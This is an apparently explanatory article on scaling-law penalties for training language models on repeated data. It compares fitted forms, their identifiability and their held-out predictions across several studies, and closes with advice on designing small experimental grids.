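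The same law can be written with a separate exponent for each input by expressing the penalty as P · R^δ · N^κ/U^ε, where ε = κγ. If all runs use the same N, κ remains unknown. Testing γ = 1 in this form means testing whether ε equals κ.

### Where repeated runs are informative

A run provides little information about the exponents if repetition adds little to its loss. Take the model with 250 million parameters and 200 million unique tokens again, and suppose that seed noise and errors in the additive law together shift each measurement of this added loss by about 0.01. Two runs at this size give an estimate of δ.

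| Extra passes in the two runs | Repetition costs | Standard error of δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 0.005 and 0.033 | 1.8 |
| 3 and 15 | 0.033 and 0.484 | 0.19 |
| 7 and 15 | 0.135 and 0.484 | 0.10 |

The true δ in this example is 0.675 above the simplified value of 1. Under the one-parameter rule, someone with only the first pair should fix δ at 1, but with either of the others they should estimate it. The last pair covers the narrowest range of R but gives the best estimate, because neither of its repetition penalties is close to the error.

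### The grid and the fits

Lovelace and colleagues trained their models on FineWeb, a filtered collection of web text. They fitted the additive law to 60 single-pass runs, using models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters and datasets of 50 million to 6 billion tokens. Then they held the law's five parameters constant and fitted each penalty to the repeated runs.

The 81 repeated runs cover a smaller range. They combine five model sizes (N), from 25 to 500 million parameters, with 50 to 800 million unique tokens (U), in 17 pairs. Most pairs have runs with 2, 4, 8, 12 and 16 passes over the data. Larger models tend to have more unique tokens, but the correlation between log N and log U is only about 0.4, which widens the standard errors of the exponents of N and U by about a tenth. The grid can therefore identify all four parameters of the penalty.

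Fitting in two stages can carry errors from the first fit into the second. The 500-million-parameter model was trained on at most 1.5 billion tokens in a single pass, but on up to 6.4 billion in the repeated runs. Beyond 1.5 billion tokens, its repetition penalty is measured against an extrapolated prediction, so any error in that prediction becomes part of the estimated penalty.

The study was repeated with strong weight decay, which shrinks the model's weights at every training step and so discourages memorisation. It was also repeated on FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of the same text. The table gives R² on the repeated-data runs used in each fit. Its first two rows are laws by Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), which discount repeated tokens instead of adding a penalty.

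| Form | Constants for repetition | FineWeb | Strong weight decay | FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted tokens | 1 | 0.583 | 0.948 | 0.627 |
| Discounted tokens and model parameters | 2 | 0.582 | 0.948 | 0.628 |
| One-parameter penalty | 1 | 0.950 | 0.989 | 0.950 |
| Two-parameter penalty | 2 | 0.953 | 0.994 | 0.951 |
| Four-parameter penalty | 4 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.992 |

The one-parameter penalty fits far better than the discount with the same number of constants. The discounted laws can predict that further passes over the data stop helping, but not that they raise the loss.

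On FineWeb, freeing κ alone (the two-parameter form) cuts the squared error by only 6%, while freeing all three exponents (the four-parameter form) cuts it by a factor of nine. If the 81 runs were independent, both changes would improve AICc. If they carry only as much information as 17 independent runs, one for each pair of N and U, the squared error must fall by about 16% for the two-parameter form to improve AICc and by about 46% for the four-parameter form. Only the four-parameter form then meets its threshold, and it does so by a wide margin.

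The distance of each exponent from 1, in standard errors, points the same way.

| Exponent | FineWeb | Strong weight decay | FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|---|
| κ in the two-parameter form | 0.3 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| κ in the four-parameter form | 4.8 | 5.9 | 9.1 |
| δ | 4.3 | 6.1 | 6.7 |
| γ | 7.1 | 0.4 | 10.2 |

These standard errors are somewhat too small because the bootstrap refits kept the additive law fixed. Even so, κ looks useless on FineWeb when it is the only free exponent, but looks clearly useful once δ and γ are also free. A researcher who added one exponent at a time, starting with κ, would have stopped at the one-parameter form. With strong weight decay, γ is well within one standard error of 1, so those runs support a three-parameter form, P · R^δ · (N/U)^κ, which the paper did not fit.

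### A constant that absorbed another term's error

The second of Muennighoff and colleagues' laws replaces both D and N in the additive law with smaller, effective quantities. For N, they start from the model size that would be compute-optimal for U unique tokens. If the real model is larger by a factor of 1 + x, its effective size is larger by a factor of only

1 + R*(1 − e^(−x/R*)).

R* is a fitted constant for excess parameters. Muennighoff and colleagues obtained R* = 5.31, so a model ten times the compute-optimal size counts as only 5.3 times that size. Under this law, it is therefore better to train smaller models for more passes over the data.

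However, they took the additive part of the law from the reconstructed runs of Hoffmann and colleagues, who used different text processing and training code, instead of fitting it to their own runs. Lovelace and colleagues tested this borrowed law on the 29 runs that made a single pass, where repetition plays no role, and found an R² of only 0.711. Refitting the additive law to those 29 runs raised R² to 0.989. A refit with α = β did equally well, so the improvement did not depend on the extra fitted parameter.

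With the refitted additive law, R* rose from 5.31 to 3,294. The model ten times the compute-optimal size now counts as 9.99 times that size, so the correction has practically vanished. Under this law, the best allocation uses larger models and fewer passes. The two discounts had raised R² by 0.346 with the borrowed additive law (from 0.445 to 0.791), but by only 0.070 with the refitted one (from 0.861 to 0.931).

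Much of the 0.346 improvement came from correcting coefficients that were wrong before any text was repeated, but it would have persuaded most researchers to keep both constants. Researchers can catch this kind of error before adding a parameter by testing the simplified law on runs where the new term should have no effect, which here are the single-pass runs.

The new value of R* should not be taken literally either, because the correction approaches zero as R* grows, so all large values fit about equally well. The fitted values were about 500,000 on the FineWeb grid and 7 million on the FineWeb-Edu grid.

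### The same penalties on older runs

Lovelace and colleagues also applied their penalties to 158 of Muennighoff and colleagues' runs, which make up to 64 passes over their data. They had not used these runs to design the penalties, and they call the result a true test of generalisation. But they refitted every coefficient to the same runs they used to measure the fit, so the test shows only that the formula is flexible enough to fit another team's data, not that it can predict those losses.

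R² on the repeated runs was 0.943, 0.955 and 0.962 for the one-, two- and four-parameter penalties, and 0.867 for the better of the two discounted laws. An additive penalty therefore fits these runs better too, but the extra exponents improve the fit much less than they did on FineWeb.

In the four-parameter form, the fitted δ also fell from 1.68 on FineWeb to 1.04 on the older runs, and κ fell from 1.35 to 0.80. On FineWeb each additional pass does more damage than the one before, while on the older runs the damage per pass is almost constant. The two sets of runs differ in architecture, tokeniser, text and maximum number of passes, so the cause is unclear. Anyone who borrows δ for a small grid should try both values.

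### Predictions of new runs

A stricter test is to use each law to choose a model size and number of passes for a given budget of text and compute, then train a model with those settings. Lovelace and colleagues ran this test on the additive law, the law with both discounts and the four-parameter penalty. The table gives each trained model's perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss).

| Unique tokens, compute | Additive law | Discounted law | Four-parameter penalty |
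|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million, 5 × 10¹⁸ | 25.31 (280M, 12 passes) | 23.91 (500M, 7 passes) | 22.90 (700M, 5 passes) |
| 500 million, 1 × 10¹⁹ | 18.95 (390M, 8 passes) | 18.65 (550M, 6 passes) | 18.48 (700M, 5 passes) |
| 500 million, 2 × 10¹⁹ | 20.44 (700M, 10 passes) | 19.34 (950M, 7 passes) | 17.73 (2.2B, 3 passes) |

The four-parameter penalty's recommendations produced the models with the lowest loss all three times, beating the discounted law's by 0.043, 0.009 and 0.087. Retraining two of them changed the loss by no more than about 0.002, so even the smallest lead is probably real.

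They did not train the models that the one- and two-parameter penalties recommend, and they report no held-out comparison of the three penalties. But their published coefficients can be used to predict the loss of every model they trained as a test. Adding three runs at the standard setting from their weight decay experiments gives 12 models, none of which was used in the fits. The table gives the average absolute error in loss.

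| Test runs | One-parameter | Two-parameter | Four-parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 2 model parameters per unique token (8 runs) | 0.022 | 0.026 | 0.027 |
| More than 2 (4 runs) | 0.141 | 0.151 | 0.042 |

On the eight runs with relatively small models, the one-parameter penalty did slightly better than the four-parameter one. On the other four, the one-parameter penalty predicted losses that were far too high, by 0.09 to 0.23. Over all 12 runs, the four-parameter penalty's average advantage is 0.030 with a standard error of 0.016, which falls short of the paired test's threshold of 2.2 standard errors. But its advantage is consistent among the large models, which are the ones that matter for choosing between a larger model and more passes over the data.

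For that choice, the one-parameter penalty fails in all three rows of the table of recommendations. Of the three models trained at each budget, it predicts the lowest loss for the models with 280 million, 550 million and 950 million parameters, respectively. None of these was the best at its budget, though the 550-million-parameter model nearly tied with the best. The four-parameter penalty ranks the three models correctly at every budget.

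At a fixed compute budget C, the model size is C/(6U(1 + R)), so the one-parameter penalty becomes P · C/(6U²) · R/(1 + R). Going from 5 to 12 passes raises this penalty by only 15%, because the smaller model almost cancels the effect of the extra passes, whereas the four-parameter penalty rises by 68%. A fit with an R² of 0.95 can therefore miss most of the difference the decision depends on.

### Weight decay and the meaning of P

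The simplified penalty is more useful for comparing training recipes because one number describes all the harm from repeating data. Lovelace and colleagues fitted P separately at four settings of weight decay.

| Weight decay | P, one-parameter form | Loss floor E |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (standard) | 0.0231 | 1.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.0129 | 1.91 |
| 1.0 (strong) | 0.0071 | 2.05 |
| 3.0 | 0.0008 | 2.79 |

Stronger weight decay reduces the extra loss from repeating data but raises the loss without repetition. Switching the text to FineWeb-Edu, by contrast, changed P by only 5%.

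In the four-parameter form, P alone does not show how large the repetition penalty is. It rises from 3 × 10⁻⁷ at standard weight decay to 4 × 10⁻³ at the strong setting, even though the penalty falls. P is the penalty for one extra pass by a one-parameter model on one token, so a small change in an exponent changes P enormously. Comparing two four-parameter fits therefore requires calculating the penalty each gives at a realistic point. For 250 million parameters, 200 million tokens and eight passes, strong weight decay lowers the penalty from 0.135 to 0.039, a fall of about 70%, as in the one-parameter fits.

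The dependence on weight decay also affects what the exponents mean. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, searched for the best learning rate and weight decay at 110 combinations of U, N and number of passes. The best weight decay rose as the number of passes to the power 0.66, so doubling the passes called for about 58% more. A grid with constant weight decay is therefore tuned worse as R grows, and the poor tuning may account for part of a large δ.

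Baron and colleagues also noticed that the four-parameter penalty makes a strange prediction for small texts, that the best achievable loss rises with compute beyond a certain budget. Once U is fixed, extra compute can only go to a larger model or more passes, and both raise the penalty. Lovelace and colleagues' own test runs with 250 million unique tokens show a slight rise. At standard weight decay, doubling the compute from 5 × 10¹⁸ operations raised the recommended model's perplexity from 22.91 to 23.13. With strong weight decay, the same doubling lowered it from 21.66 to 20.34. The prediction seems right for a fixed training recipe, but it is not a general limit on what models can learn from repeated text.

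### Adding an ensemble term

The remedy that Baron and colleagues propose, besides better tuning, is to train M separate models and average their predictions. They subtract a further term from the four-parameter law, with T = 1 + R for the total number of passes:

F/(N^ν U^ε T^ρ) · (1 − 1/M)^μ

This adds five parameters, for a total of 14. If every run trains a single model, M is 1 and the term is zero, so none of the five is identifiable.

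They tested the full law in two ways, on both their own runs and another team's. They left out one combination of U, N and T at a time, and they fitted the law to runs below a compute limit and predicted the rest. In all four tests, the full law had a clearly lower error than both the law without the ensemble term and a version that treats M models of size N as one model of size NM.

These comparisons show that ensembles need their own term, but not that the term needs five parameters, because neither rival formula contains a simpler version of it. A natural simpler version would set μ to 1, which follows if averaging M independent models divides the variance of their predictions by M.

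### A cost that does not depend on the number of passes

The eight-parameter law of Bryant and Liu handles repetition differently. With D for all training tokens, U for the unique ones and L₀ for the loss of a model that guesses uniformly, it is

L = E + (L₀ − E) · h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/D^β + c · N^γ/U^δ.

The last term of h, which represents overfitting, can omit the number of passes because L is the lowest loss at any point during training, not the loss at the end. Planning too many passes does not worsen the result for someone who stops at the best checkpoint. Lovelace and colleagues use the final loss, so the errors of the two laws cannot be compared directly. A researcher has to decide which loss to record before choosing between the laws.

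Bryant and Liu list the runs that identify each parameter of their law.

| Parameters | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| E | Large N, U and D together |
| a and α | Several model sizes, with large U and D |
| b and β | Several values of D, with large N and U |
| c, γ and δ | Small U at several model sizes, and several numbers of passes |

For the last row, runs that vary only U determine δ but cannot separate c from γ, and runs that vary only N determine γ but cannot separate c from δ.

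The overfitting term makes the law more accurate on repeated text. Bryant and Liu fitted the law without the highest-compute runs from Muennighoff and colleagues. On those runs, its error in log loss was 0.060 with the term and 0.114 without it. Muennighoff and colleagues' own law had an error of 0.083.

The overfitting term still contributes on single-pass runs, where no text is repeated and D equals U. On the reconstructed Chinchilla runs, it makes up 64% of h at the centre of the grid. Its fitted δ is 0.18 and its fitted γ is close to zero, so it acts as a second power law in the number of tokens. Including it cuts the error on held-out high-compute runs from 0.021 to 0.008.

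Adding the overfitting term lowers the error on the Farseer runs from 0.020 to 0.005. The fitted γ is 0.20, so the term depends on both N and the number of tokens, and its mixed derivative is negative. Videau and colleagues measured an interaction of the same sign on the same grid. The term probably helps because it approximates an interaction missing from the additive law, so these fits should not be used to predict the effect of repeating text.

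The penalties of Lovelace and colleagues are safer with single-pass runs. When R = 0, all three are exactly zero, whatever their parameters. Such runs therefore cannot be used to estimate the penalty's parameters, but the penalty cannot distort the rest of the law.

### Mixing in rewritten text

Another way to stretch limited text is to have a language model rewrite it. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained models on mixtures of 5 billion natural tokens, repeated as needed, and new rewrites of them. Their penalty for repetition is P · (1 − q)^s · R, where q is the share of rewritten tokens and R is the number of extra passes over the natural text only.

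They fitted the law separately at each of four model sizes, with U always 5 billion. N/U is therefore constant within each fit and merges into P, so no single fit can identify κ or γ. The runs without rewrites make 2 to 17 extra passes, which is enough to identify δ, the power of R, but the law fixes δ at 1. Each fit already has nine parameters for 36 runs.

The fitted laws then predicted the loss at two larger compute budgets. At the mixtures they recommended, the measured loss was within 0.74% of the prediction for every model size. This is a good test of the recommended mixture but a weak test of the penalty. The recommended mixtures for the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, involve only about 8 and 10 passes over the natural text, which is well inside the range of the fit.

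Roberts and colleagues also tested whether the compute-optimal number of tokens depends on q when natural text is plentiful. Letting the optimum vary with q added ten parameters and lowered the typical error over 583 runs from 0.0083 to 0.0076 bits per byte. A bootstrap test rejected the simplified law (p = 1/401). Yet using one optimum for every q never changed the chosen model size by more than one step on their grid, and it raised the loss by at most 0.0015. They kept the simplified law, which is sensible because the dependence on q, though real, made little difference to the decision.

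A rival law shows the risk of extrapolating to larger models. According to Roberts and colleagues, Qin and colleagues (2026) fitted a discount for repeated and paraphrased tokens to models with 14 to 600 million parameters, and projected that paraphrasing would stop helping beyond 7 billion. Roberts and colleagues then trained a 22-billion-parameter model on data that was 32% rewritten text. It scored 0.983 bits per byte, compared with 1.061 for natural text alone. The projected limit did not hold in this setting, but the two teams used different data and mixtures, so the result does not refute the whole discount formula.

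### Choosing a penalty for a small grid

Without runs that repeat data, only the additive law is worth fitting, and it gives no usable forecast for many passes. Runs that repeat data at a single model size and text size support fitting c · R^δ, but only for that pair. Extending the forecast to other sizes requires assuming that the penalty for repetition grows as N/U, which can fail badly, as it did for Lovelace and colleagues' largest test models.

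If the budget allows four to seven well-placed runs on repeated data that vary N, U and R, the one-parameter penalty is a reasonable formula to fit first for models with fewer than about two parameters per unique token. A second fit can take δ, κ and γ from a grid of runs with a similar training recipe and estimate only P. If the two fits lead to different model choices, the next run should train one of those models.

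Eight repeated runs, covering every combination of two model sizes, two text sizes and two numbers of passes, can identify the four-parameter penalty and leave four degrees of freedom to check the fit. The repetition penalty should be well above the noise in most of these runs. δ is the best exponent to free first, because two runs that differ only in R can estimate it, whatever the values of κ and γ. A pair of runs with equal N/U and equal R then tests whether γ can stay at 1. The full form is well supported on grids like that of Lovelace and colleagues, which has about 80 repeated runs over 17 pairs of N and U. Even there, it is supported only for the weight decay used in the runs.
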